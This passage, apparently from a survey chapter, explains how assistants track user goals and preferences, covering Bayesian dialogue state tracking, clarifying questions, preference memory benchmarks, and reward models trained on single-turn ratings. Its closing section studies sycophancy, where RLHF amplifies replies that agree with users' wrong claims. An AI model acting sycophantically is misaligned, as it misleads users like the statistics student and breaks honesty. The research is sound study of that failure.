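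A user can come to depend on an assistant without craving it. A student who has asked for bare answers all term may no longer be able to do the exercises alone, so working without the assistant is harder than it was in the first week. The student then returns every night, which looks like evidence of lasting usefulness. To find out whether it is, a developer would need to measure how well such students work on their own. If the most frequent users are getting worse at unaided exercises, their frequent use is poor evidence that the assistant serves their goal.

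## Tracking a goal across the turns of a dialogue

Most of the methods described so far need records of many sessions, but an assistant also has to decide what to do partway through a single conversation. Engineers who build booking and information services have worked on this problem since the 1990s. They call it *dialogue state tracking*, which means estimating what a user wants as the conversation goes on.

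### Slots, values and beliefs

These systems treat a conversation as a form, hidden from the user, with *slots* that each have a list of permitted *values*. *YARBUS* (Fix and Frezza-Buet, 2015) uses a public dataset of people looking for a restaurant, where the form has four slots: area, name, type of food and price range. The food slot alone has 92 values, and the whole form can be filled in 374,325 ways, including those that leave slots empty.

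Weisz and colleagues distinguish a user's goal from the intent of a single turn. The goal is the whole set of constraints, such as a cheap Chinese restaurant in the north of the city, while an intent might be to confirm what the system said, add a criterion or ask for more information. Someone who asks for a phone number hasn't changed their mind about the food, so a tracker has to store the goal and the intent separately. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) divides what the system tracks into the user's goal, the intent of the latest utterance and the history of the dialogue.

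The system can't observe the goal directly. Young and colleagues report that speech recognisers of the time got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars, so a system that trusted whatever it heard would often have made the wrong booking. The systems they review keep a *belief state* instead, which is a probability distribution over the possible goals, and update it every turn. The update combines four things:

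- how likely the recogniser is to produce this output, given what the user really said
- how likely a user with a particular goal is to say that, given the system's last utterance
- how likely the goal is to have changed since the previous turn
- what the system remembers of the dialogue so far.

A single misheard word then does limited damage, and the belief in the right value grows if the user repeats it.

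Typed conversation has no speech recognition errors, because the assistant receives exactly what the student wrote. The remaining uncertainty is about what kind of student writes "just give me the answer".

### Updating a belief when the goal can change

Many early trackers modelled the user's goal as fixed throughout the dialogue. Thomson and Young's model in *Bayesian update of dialogue state* (2010) allows it to change. Each slot has one probability of keeping its value from one turn to the next and another of moving to each other value, and both can depend on what the system has just said. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) also lets the probability of a change depend on the context. A tutoring system built this way could assign a higher probability to a change of goal on the night before an exam.

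Suppose the student has one of two goals, "learn" or "only the answer". Before the first request for an answer, the assistant gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The goal switches, in either direction, with probability 0.05 per turn. A student who wants to learn sends "just give me the answer" with probability 0.2, and one who wants only the answer sends it with probability 0.7. (All these numbers are invented.) The assistant updates its belief in three steps:

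1. It allows for a switch. The probability of "only the answer" becomes 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14, which leaves 0.86 for "learn".
2. It multiplies each probability by the chance of the message under that goal. This gives 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.098 for "only the answer" and 0.86 × 0.2 = 0.172 for "learn".
3. It rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The new probability of "only the answer" is 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.172) = 0.36.

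After one request, the student probably still wants to learn. A second request in a row raises the probability that the student wants only the answer to 0.68, and a third raises it to 0.87.

A tracker that overwrites slots would change its estimate of the goal at the first request. Fix and Frezza-Buet's system replaces the old value with any new one the user mentions, and it did well against far more elaborate trackers. This works because people who say "Chinese food" nearly always want Chinese food. Overwriting gives the same result as the Bayesian update if nobody with the old goal would ever send the new message. That is almost true for restaurant requests, but here a student who wants to learn sends the message a fifth of the time.

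Under another of their rules, the tracker accepts any value the system has mentioned in passing, unless the user objects. If an assistant wrote "Since you only want answers, it's 2.4" and the student carried on, the tracker would record "only the answer" as the goal. Such silence can be weak evidence of what someone wants, as it was with the employees who kept whatever pension contribution their employer had set.

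The switching probability controls how quickly old evidence stops counting. The middle columns of the table repeat the calculation above with other values. For the last column, the assistant starts at 0.1 and first sees eight requests for explanations, each with probability 0.8 under "learn" and 0.3 under "only the answer".

| Switching probability | After one request | After two | After three | Requests needed to pass 0.5 after eight turns of explanations |
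|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |

If the assistant assumes that goals never switch, a student who gives up on statistics at turn nine has to ask for the answer nine times before the assistant treats getting the answer as the more likely goal. With a switch probability of 0.5, the assistant ignores everything before the current turn, so repeating the request makes no difference. Thomson and Young use a constant switch probability partly because it makes the calculation much faster. One constant is unlikely to suit every goal, since people presumably change their minds about a price range more easily than about learning statistics.

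### Three requests from one tired student

The figure of 0.87 also depends on treating each request as separate evidence. If the student is tired, the same tiredness causes all three requests.

Suppose that a fifth of the students who want to learn are too tired for explanations tonight and stay that way all session. They send "just give me the answer" with probability 0.7, exactly like students who want only the answer, while the rest of the learners send it with probability 0.075. Averaged over all learners, the probability is still 0.2. With no switching, the belief in "only the answer" is:

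| Requests in a row | Ignoring tiredness | Allowing for tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The belief stays at about 0.36 however often the student repeats the request, because tired learners and students who want only answers behave the same way tonight. Averaging many turns from one session has a similar limit, as described earlier. To tell the two apart, the assistant has to ask or use preferences kept from other sessions, which the next section covers.

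### When a clarifying question pays

A tracker can treat asking as one more action to choose from, alongside explaining and answering. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an assistant that recommends flights. It calculates the *expected utility* of each flight by taking the flight's value under every possible set of preferences and weighting each value by the belief in that set. The same calculation gives the value of a question:

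gain from asking = expected utility of the best reply once the goal is known − expected utility of the best reply now

The question is worth asking if this gain, the *value of information*, outweighs the burden of the interruption. Thomson and Young trace the use of the value of information in dialogue systems to work by Horvitz and colleagues in 1999.

Suppose a reply that fits the student's goal is worth 10 and one that doesn't is worth nothing. At a belief of 0.36, an explanation is worth 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 and a bare answer is worth 3.6, so the assistant should explain if it can't ask. If a question would reveal the goal for certain, the assistant could give a reply worth 10, which is 3.6 more than explaining without asking. In the next table, an interruption subtracts 2 from the value of a reply.

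| Belief in "only the answer" | Best reply without asking | Gain from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Explanation, worth 9.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.36 | Explanation, worth 6.4 | 3.6 | Yes |
| 0.68 | Bare answer, worth 6.8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 0.87 | Bare answer, worth 8.7 | 1.3 | No |

The gain from asking is smaller if the student's answer is unreliable. If students say "only the answer" with the same probabilities as before, 0.7 and 0.2, the gain at 0.36 drops from 3.6 to about 1.2 and the question is no longer worth asking. The wording therefore matters. "Answer or explanation?" invites a tired student to state a momentary preference, which the assistant already knows, so a better question is one about the goal, such as "Do you still want to be able to do these on your own in the exam?"

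Asking about the goal is also less useful when one reply serves both goals. If the number with two lines of working is worth 8 whatever the student wants, knowing the goal adds at most 2, which is barely enough to make up for the interruption.

Designers of task-oriented systems usually set the penalty for asking a question through the reward they train on. Weisz and colleagues subtract a small constant for every turn and add a reward at the end if the user succeeds. Keizer and Rieser (2018), in *Towards Learning Transferable Conversational Skills using Multi-dimensional Dialogue Modelling*, subtract 1 per turn and add 30 when the system satisfies the goal. With those values, a question that takes one turn is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 1/30, or about three percentage points. A system trained this way should ask about almost any real doubt, which makes sense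 when a mistake means the wrong booking.

In open conversation, a wrong guess often wastes only one turn, because the student can type "no, explain it". At a belief of 0.36, explaining without asking wastes 0.36 turns on average, while a question always takes one, so guessing is better. The case for asking is much stronger when the user won't notice the mistake, as when a student accepts bare answers all term and discovers the problem in the exam. Assistants may still ask too rarely, because raters sometimes penalise clarifying questions, as a later section explains.

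A reward model could use the belief state too, by scoring each reply once per goal and averaging the scores, weighted by the probability of each goal. Suppose the bare answer is two points ahead for a student who wants only answers and one point behind for a student who wants to learn. If the probability that the student wants only answers is 0.36, the bare answer leads by 0.36 × 2 − 0.64 × 1 = 0.08 points, almost a tie. At 0.68, it leads by 1.04 points. To train such a model, the developer would need ratings from people whose goals were known.

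### Language models as trackers

A language model can read the whole conversation and reply without filling in any form, so its estimate of the user's goal stays implicit. Tests that make models state their estimates have found those estimates unreliable. In one *BayesBench* (2026) task, seven open-weight models had to infer a film viewer's type from ratings that arrived turn by turn. Models inferred hidden quantities as evidence accumulated, and larger ones did so better, but this didn't lead to well-calibrated predictions of, for example, how a viewer would rate another film. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models updated their beliefs inaccurately in both test environments, and that using their estimates instead of exact Bayesian calculation lowered final success rates by at least 30%.

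*BED-LLM* (2025), a paper on choosing informative questions, found that when earlier answers were simply left in the prompt, the model's beliefs often contradicted them. A clarifying question doesn't help if the model then ignores the reply. One remedy would be to have the model estimate how likely a message is under each goal, and have ordinary code multiply those estimates to update the probability of each goal.

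Other researchers have a language model record the state of the goal after every turn. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) call their version *user goal state tracking* in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*. It breaks a goal into parts, such as "book a flight", "get an aisle seat" and "you are a private person and reveal little about yourself". Tasks and requirements start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. The model marks preferences, facts about the user and rules for the user's behaviour as aligned or misaligned with what the user has said.

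The tracker was built for simulated users, which developers use to train and test assistants. The simulators tested failed to follow 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals. For example, a simulated customer might accept store credit despite having instructions to get a refund. Showing the simulator its current goal state before each message raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points, and further training based on the tracker brought the gain to as much as 14.1 points. This also matters for assistants, because a simulated student that loses track of its goal to learn would mistakenly reward answers without explanations. But the simulator receives its goal in advance, so the tracker measures progress towards a known goal and doesn't have to infer one.

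Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *OnGoal*, do infer goals from what real users type. Their chat interface runs three steps:

1. *Infer.* A language model picks out the questions, requests, offers and suggestions in the user's message and lists each as a goal.
2. *Merge.* It compares these with the existing list, then combines similar goals, replaces a goal with a similar or contradictory new one, or keeps both.
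3. *Evaluate.* It judges whether the assistant's reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each goal, and shows the user the verdict with supporting quotations.

The definition in the first step covers momentary preferences as well as lasting goals. "I want to understand this for the exam" and "just give me the answer" would both enter the list as requests, and the merge step could replace the older one with the newer. A student can prevent this by locking the older goal, which marks it as lasting.

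Twenty people used either OnGoal or a plainer version of the interface for a writing task with six partly contradictory goals. Those using OnGoal reported less mental demand (2.7 against 3.9 on a five-point scale) and less effort in reviewing their progress (2.0 against 3.2). Their replies satisfied about as many of the goals, 3.7 on average compared with 3.8, so the tracking helped people monitor their goals more than achieve them. They rated the inferring and merging steps at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy and the evaluations at 2.9. Coscia and colleagues supplied the six goals in advance and kept them fixed throughout, so the study is weak evidence about whether the system can recognise a real change of goal.

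### Two benchmarks for shifting goals

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and then disputing one. The customer often says explicitly when the goal changes. An assistant "recovers" from a change if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. The table covers the newly written airline and retail tasks.

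| Model | Airline recovery | Airline task success | Retail recovery | Retail task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 59.5% | 88.0% | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 69.9% | 89.5% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o acknowledged the most goal shifts on airline tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did more of what the tasks required. Acknowledging a new goal is evidently easier than acting on it. In retail, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant, mostly repeats of lookups it had just made. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested. In these tasks, the customer's latest goal is always the right one to work on, so a tracker that overwrites its slots would suit them well.

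In *TurnFlow*, a newer benchmark, the mistake is often following the latest request. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 490 scenarios in which simulated users gradually reveal facts and constraints.

| Type of scenario | What the model has to do | Average pass rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful constraints | Keep track of constraints as the user adds, corrects and drops them | 92% | 87–96% |
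| Constraint collision | Satisfy several constraints from different turns at once | 57% | 49–79% |
| Preference override | Let a hard requirement outrank a soft preference | 57% | 48–73% |
| Goal shift | Return to an unresolved decision when the user has moved on to carrying it out | 25% | 11–54% |
| Scope creep | Object when a project has outgrown the user's means | 25% | 10–44% |

In one goal-shift scenario, a new graduate asks whether a plan to find eight social-media clients within three months is viable. The assistant points out problems with the time and prices involved. A few turns later, the user is about to walk into a shop to pitch for business and asks whether there is anything else to consider. Kimi-K2.5 passed by stopping the user and returning to the unsolved problems. A model listed as OAI-5.5 had raised the same concerns earlier but failed because it gave tips for the pitch.

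"Goal shift" therefore has nearly opposite meanings in the two benchmarks, and their scores aren't comparable. Rana and colleagues test whether an assistant follows a user to a new goal, while Chen and colleagues test whether it remembers that the old question is still open. An assistant needs both abilities, and improving one could easily harm the other.

The models' high scores on constraints make forgetting an unlikely explanation for the goal-shift failures. To test this, Chen and colleagues took cases that models consistently failed and put all the user's information into a single prompt. This fixed 81% of the failures on stateful constraints but only one of 64 on goal shift. They conclude that models have difficulty abandoning an outdated plan, even when given all the facts. That may be right, but with the single prompt, models also failed 19 of the 22 goal-shift cases they had previously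 passed. One possible reason is that the prompt contained only the user's side of the conversation, which left out the models' earlier warnings.

Pass rates depend heavily on the details of the test. A model listed as ANTH-O-4.6 passed 14% of goal-shift scenarios in the original evaluation and 33% after the researchers revised the scenarios and changed the simulator. Goal shift and scope creep were the hardest scenario types in both evaluations.

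The pass criteria also reflect the researchers' judgement of how an assistant should behave. Human judges accepted the criteria in 89% of 100 audited scenarios. But the graduate may have read the warnings, decided to take the risk and wanted only practical advice, in which case a response that failed the test would have served them better. The request alone doesn't show whether the user has settled the question or forgotten it, so it would help to ask.

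### What fixed slots miss

Slots suit restaurant searches because designers can list everything a caller might want. Coscia and colleagues point out that open-ended conversations with language models have no such list, and that users' goals develop as they talk. Flat lists of values also can't express how one request depends on another. *Conversational Semantic Parsing for Dialog State Tracking* (Cheng, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Direction to my next meeting", where the system has to look up the destination in a calendar. The paper represents goals as trees instead. When a user starts a completely new goal, the system replaces the current state but keeps the old one on a stack, so someone who checks their calendar halfway through booking a flight can resume the booking.

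A stack would let the student return to learning statistics after a detour. But it treats the goals as alternatives, even though the student at turn nine wants both to understand statistics and to go to bed.

An ordinary slot doesn't record how firmly the user holds a preference either. When Chen and colleagues told their models to keep track of everything the user had said, the overall pass rate hardly changed, going from 37.2% to 36.8%. In one case, a user had said they generally liked doing repairs themselves. With the tracking instruction, the model treated this as a strict rule and recommended replacing a 200-amp electrical panel without an electrician. Asking models to summarise the conversation as they went raised the pass rate only to 37.7%, and one summary recorded a proposed sale as settled when the user hadn't yet decided whether to sell.

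Both errors come from recording a preference without its strength or status. A more useful record of the student's session would have two entries, such as "understand statistics, firm, until the exam" and "short answers, probably tiredness, until bedtime". The request at turn nine could then be added without erasing the older goal.

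## Which preferences to remember and when to apply them

An assistant that keeps a record like this between sessions must decide whether to store each preference, when to retire it, and whether it applies to the current request. The last decision is separate because a preference can still be valid but not suit a particular request. For example, a man who loves horror films still loves them when he asks what to watch with his six-year-old, but a horror film would be a poor recommendation.

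### What to store

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit rule for deciding which preferences to remember. They built profiles of 200 users from a month of social-media activity, which included more than a million events. For each event other than a skipped post, a language model proposed up to three preferences that might explain it. The researchers then added up the evidence for each proposed preference across the user's history, counting 1 point for an explicit event, such as a like or a comment, and 0.5 for an implicit one, such as watching a video nearly to the end.

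| Kind of preference | Points needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term, from explicit evidence | 20 | 20 |
| Long-term, from implicit evidence | 50 | 100 |
| Short-term intent, such as planning a trip | 3 | 3 explicit or 6 implicit |

Short-term intents need fewer points because there is less time for points to accumulate. A single skipped post doesn't count, since the user may just have been scrolling quickly, but many skips of similar posts in a short time can establish a dislike.

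Jiang and colleagues found these thresholds empirically for this one dataset, and they would work badly in conversation. Each user in the dataset generated more than 4,000 events in the month, and about 5% of those, or 200, were explicit. A student is unlikely to tell an assistant the same goal twenty times. They might mention the exam once and type "just give me the answer" three times in one evening. Under this rule, the three requests would qualify as a short-term intent, while the exam would get one point and not qualify as an intent at all. A direct statement of a goal should therefore count for much more than a like.

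The score also counts events rather than days, so twenty likes in one evening would be enough for a long-term preference, even if they all came from the same mood. An assistant could guard against this by requiring evidence from several sessions.

Jiang and colleagues also classified 1,554 sustained interests by how they developed over the month. Users kept returning to 77% of them, 13% faded, 8% were growing and 1% were bursts, or short spikes of activity. While a burst is happening, it could be a passing need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest. The electronics buyer's evening of baby clothes was one such burst. If the assistant can't ask the user, it can store the burst as a tentative entry and drop it unless later sessions support it.

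Bursts are probably more common than the 1% figure suggests, since the count covers only sustained interests. The 77% may also overstate how steady individuals are, because the dataset protects privacy by pooling the histories of about ten people with similar interests and drawing each "user" from the pool. The steady habits of nine people could therefore hide a change in the tenth.

### When to retire a preference

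Some preferences expire. Once a user has taken a cruise, they no longer need advice on planning it. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models kept using short-term preferences after they had expired. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of cases when working from its own notes about the user. With Mem0, a commercial memory product that retrieves the stored facts most similar to the request, the figure was 51%. Searching by similarity doesn't rank expired facts any lower, so a stored short-term preference needs an end date.

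Other preferences end because the user's life changes, and the user may never say so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. The user mentions the event but not the new preference, though later conversations may reveal it. In one case, a restaurant owner asks for comfort after a break-up and says she would like more stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant and a national award, her simulated preference changes from stories to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose from five replies, including an inspiring story, which fits her old preference, and a three-step plan, which fits the new one.

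Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, choosing correctly on 52.8% of the 4,245 questions. The average was 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. When models were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

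Accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so models did almost as badly when there was nothing to update. These figures show only a small effect to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models fail to update their beliefs about users. The share of wrong answers that reflected the old preference also varied with the model that generated the questions. It was 38.2% for questions from OpenAI's o3, but only 24.6% for those from Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied more than half of the benchmark.

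A smaller test with two newer models gives stronger evidence. On 200 questions about changed preferences, Li and colleagues varied what the models could read:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

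In the second row, the models mostly failed to work out what the event implied. Trouble finding the evidence can't explain these failures, because the prompt contained little else. The models did worse when they took notes, even though they had been told to record any preference that had changed.

Searching the history doesn't help either, because a conversation about a fire doesn't mention how someone likes to be encouraged. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

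People could usually infer the new preference. Three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event for 60 questions, and a majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of them. But Li and colleagues had designed these events to change what the user wanted, and most real events don't change preferences much. To calibrate their simulation, they followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each participant described an experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale before and after it. Between two and five of the six ratings moved by three points or more in only 17.5% of 470 events.

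Some of that movement may be noise, since the estimate doesn't subtract how much ratings drift when nothing happens. But most planned experiences are presumably milder than a fire or a promotion, so major events could shift ratings more. Until there is better evidence, an assistant that hears about a new job shouldn't delete the user's old preferences. It can treat the related ones as less certain, which in a belief tracker means a higher switching probability, and ask about them sooner. The same applies to a reward model that takes the user's stored preferences as input, because an outdated entry would make it score replies the user no longer wants too highly.

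*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who order food, book hotels and buy train tickets through an assistant. Each user's preferences change about 48 times. Users never state some of these changes, such as wanting lighter meals during an illness or no longer having the needs that came with a pregnancy. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing an average of 50% of tasks when it could read the full history, 45% when it used notes that it kept and rewrote, and 43% when a search retrieved old records.

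These averages are weak evidence about retiring preferences, because Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for tasks that follow a change. Also, three quarters of the changes are additions, which an assistant could handle without deleting anything. In a more informative case study from the same paper, a user switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes and later gave up pork. The rewritten notes crossed out the old tastes, but the search still returned records of spicy Sichuan food and a pork hotpot whenever they resembled the new request.

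When Chen and colleagues gave models the user's true current preferences, the Claude models still averaged only 51% and the DeepSeek models 53%. An assistant therefore has to use preferences well in addition to keeping a correct, up-to-date record of them.

### Whether a preference applies now

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolates the third decision by holding everything constant except the situation. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. In one pair, the user likes food so spicy that it numbs the mouth, and asks "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is eating alone, and in the second, they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user still has the preference in the second situation, but it shouldn't decide the order.

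Each model took the test in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, it chose from four replies, the same four in both situations. One reply followed the preference, two set it aside and one was off topic. In the open-ended format, the model wrote its own reply. The prompt contained the preference and 15 other memories, with an instruction to use memories when relevant but not to force them in.

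| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Used the preference in both written replies | Both written replies right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
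| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Choosing at random would succeed in 12.5% of pairs, so most models could clearly recognise when a preference applied. They rarely acted on this when writing. Claude Opus 5 was the best at choosing but only sixth at writing. When a model had chosen correctly both times in a pair, it still used the preference in both written replies 72–92% of the time. Lu and colleagues suggest that the list of replies helps by showing the model that it could set the preference aside. The last two columns leave out 6–18% of pairs because the researchers excluded invalid outputs and replies that hedged, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company."

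In another pair, the user is ordering at a market counter and has a stored preference for drinking only single-origin, hand-poured coffee. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending a hand-poured coffee when the user had plenty of credit, and the one recommending the house drip coffee when the credit covered only the self-service urn. But when it wrote its own reply to the second situation, it began "Skip the urn" and advised spending the credit on food and walking to another coffee shop, since the afternoon was free. The automated judge marked this reply as a failure because it didn't work within the user's budget. That judgment is debatable, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice.

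A stricter prompt, which distinguished between a preference being true and applying now, helped models choose replies more than it helped them write replies. With this prompt, Claude Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference-following reply in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%. But it also chose that reply less often when that was the correct choice, in 68% of cases, down from 76%. Six of the other seven models showed the same trade-off. For written replies, Lu and colleagues report results under the stricter prompt for five models. GPT-6 Astra improved most, getting both replies right in 26.8% of pairs, up from 17.9%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations, including the one where it didn't apply, slightly more often than before.

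Filtering memories by relevance wouldn't solve the problem, because the preference is relevant both where it fits and where it doesn't. A classifier given only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. Another classifier was also given the situation and had to decide separately whether the preference applied. It classified the preference as applicable in 88% of the situations where it fitted and 25% of those where it didn't. This suggests deciding whether the preference applies before writing the reply, although Lu and colleagues haven't tested whether a model would follow that decision.

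When the assistant doesn't know enough about the situation to tell which preference applies, it should ask. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a user who likes strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting, without saying when the meeting is. Claude models averaged 27% on tasks like this, where they had to notice that information was missing, compared with 46% on ordinary tasks that depended on preferences.

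An assistant can also overlook a preference that does apply. Another user wanted deliveries only from shops rated 4.3 or higher. When she ordered a Cantonese dessert, the search-based memory retrieved her preference for durian but missed her rule about ratings, which had nothing to do with desserts. The assistant ordered durian soup from a shop rated 4.0, although a shop rated 5.0 sold the same dish. A standing rule like this should be in the assistant's context for every order.

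### Using a preference too much

Using a preference isn't always a yes-or-no decision. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, distinguish three ways of treating it. The assistant can *ignore* the preference, let it *support* the reply alongside general suggestions, or let it *dominate* the reply. For example, someone who likes Thai food and asks for dinner ideas might want one or two Thai dishes among others, while a vegetarian wants only vegetarian ones. Their benchmark, RPEval, names the mistakes that follow from the wrong choice:

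| What the reply does | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the preference | Correct | Under-personalised | Under-personalised |
| Mixes it with general suggestions | Redundant | Correct | Redundant |
| Follows it alone | Filter bubble | Filter bubble | Correct |

In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for music to help them sleep. The remembered preference and the request are both about music, but applying the preference would keep the user awake.

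In 86% of such cases, people correctly said that the preference should play no part. The four models tested, all now old, did so in 6% to 38%. They did better when a preference should dominate, scoring 24% to 96%. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 did score lower than GPT-4.1 (12% against 28%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest, so these four results don't establish a trend.

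The proposed remedy is to infer the user's intention from the wording of the request. For each possible intention, a language model writes the request that a user with that intention would have typed, and compares it with the real one. For example, someone who wanted strongly rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so. The method ranks the intentions by how well the generated requests match the real one, ranks them again by how plausible each intention is given the user's preferences, and picks the one with the best combined rank.

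Feng and colleagues tested this approach on cases that a commercial assistant had got wrong. The approach handled every preference correctly in 73% of the cases, compared with 48% for a plain prompt and 13% for a prompt that reminded the model to judge whether each memory applied. Together with the weak effect of Lu and colleagues' stricter prompt, the 13% result suggests that telling a model to be careful isn't a reliable solution.

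*Over-personalisation* means using true information about someone where it is irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery. They tested how well models avoided this when given either the user's full history or compact notes. Using notes instead of the full history lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75% to 71% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from under 60% to about 70%. Gemini had often repeated private events from the full history. Adding 40 sensitive posts to its notes lowered its score by 5.5 points, while adding 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. Both models also scored higher with notes written by GPT-5.5 than with notes written by Gemini, so what is stored affects how an assistant behaves later.

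### Simulated users and automated judges

Researchers can't normally know what a real person wants on a given day, so they use simulated users and decide in advance which answer is right. A real restaurant owner might have been happy with either the story or the plan, and could have told the assistant if it chose badly. None of these benchmarks measures whether real users prefer replies that use memory, a question that a later section covers.

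Lu and colleagues had two people review only 200 of their pairs, after revising the situations in 107 of them. The reviewers agreed 99% of the time about whether a preference applied. Both supported the original labels for all 93 unrevised pairs, but the review can't show how sound the other 107 were in the form the models saw.

Automated judges add their own errors. Feng and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with those of two people and found close agreement (0.87, where 1 is perfect). In *PairPref*, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the written replies, and nobody checked its judgements. Its verdicts on whether a reply used the preference are probably sound overall, because when Lu and colleagues removed the memories from the prompt for six models, the average scores for using the preference in the wrong situation fell from 65–84 out of 100 to 8–16.

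Whether a reply suits the situation is harder to judge, as the coffee example shows. But a pair fails if both replies use the preference, so the success rates would have been at most about 8% to 29% even if the judge had accepted every reply as suitable. The low scores therefore don't depend mainly on the judge's standard for suitability.

Developers could also train reward models on paired situations, preferably with labels from people. In each pair, the request and the two possible replies are the same, but the better reply changes with the situation. A reward model that gave a fixed bonus for using a stored preference would rank the replies the same way in both situations, so it would be wrong in one of them.

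## What reward models learn from ratings of single turns

Reactions to single replies are much easier to collect than paired situations, which take work to write and label. A paid rater can pick one of two replies, or a user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose the student writes, "So if I double my sample, the margin of error halves." It actually falls by about 29%, and halving it takes four times the sample. A reply that agrees is pleasant to read, but a correction better prepares the student for the exam. Much of the evidence on how ratings of single turns go wrong concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

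### From one reaction to a trained behaviour

A reward model has to score millions of replies that nobody rated, so it relies on whatever the liked replies had in common. If users tend to like replies that agree with them, agreement itself raises the score, even for a student who would have preferred a correction. Training then amplifies the pattern. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step using the ideal result of standard RLHF:

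new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of training, and the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For the student who picks the bare answer on seven nights out of ten, the bare answer scores 0.85 points higher than the explanation. Suppose that before this training the assistant gives a bare answer 20% of the time, and that all bare answers have one score and all explanations another.

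| Strength of training (β) | Share of bare answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 95% |

The reward model has learned the student's choices exactly. The student preferred responses without an explanation 70% of the time, but strong training makes the assistant give them 95% of the time, so the student rarely gets an explanation on the three nights they wanted one.

This drift doesn't always occur when raters usually prefer agreement, because the strength of their preferences matters too. Suppose the assistant could correct the student in ten equally likely ways. Raters prefer the agreeing reply over nine of them 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is very clear, over the agreeing reply 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, yet the corrections score about 0.1 points higher on average, so gentle training would reduce sycophancy.

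Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, which were the majority.

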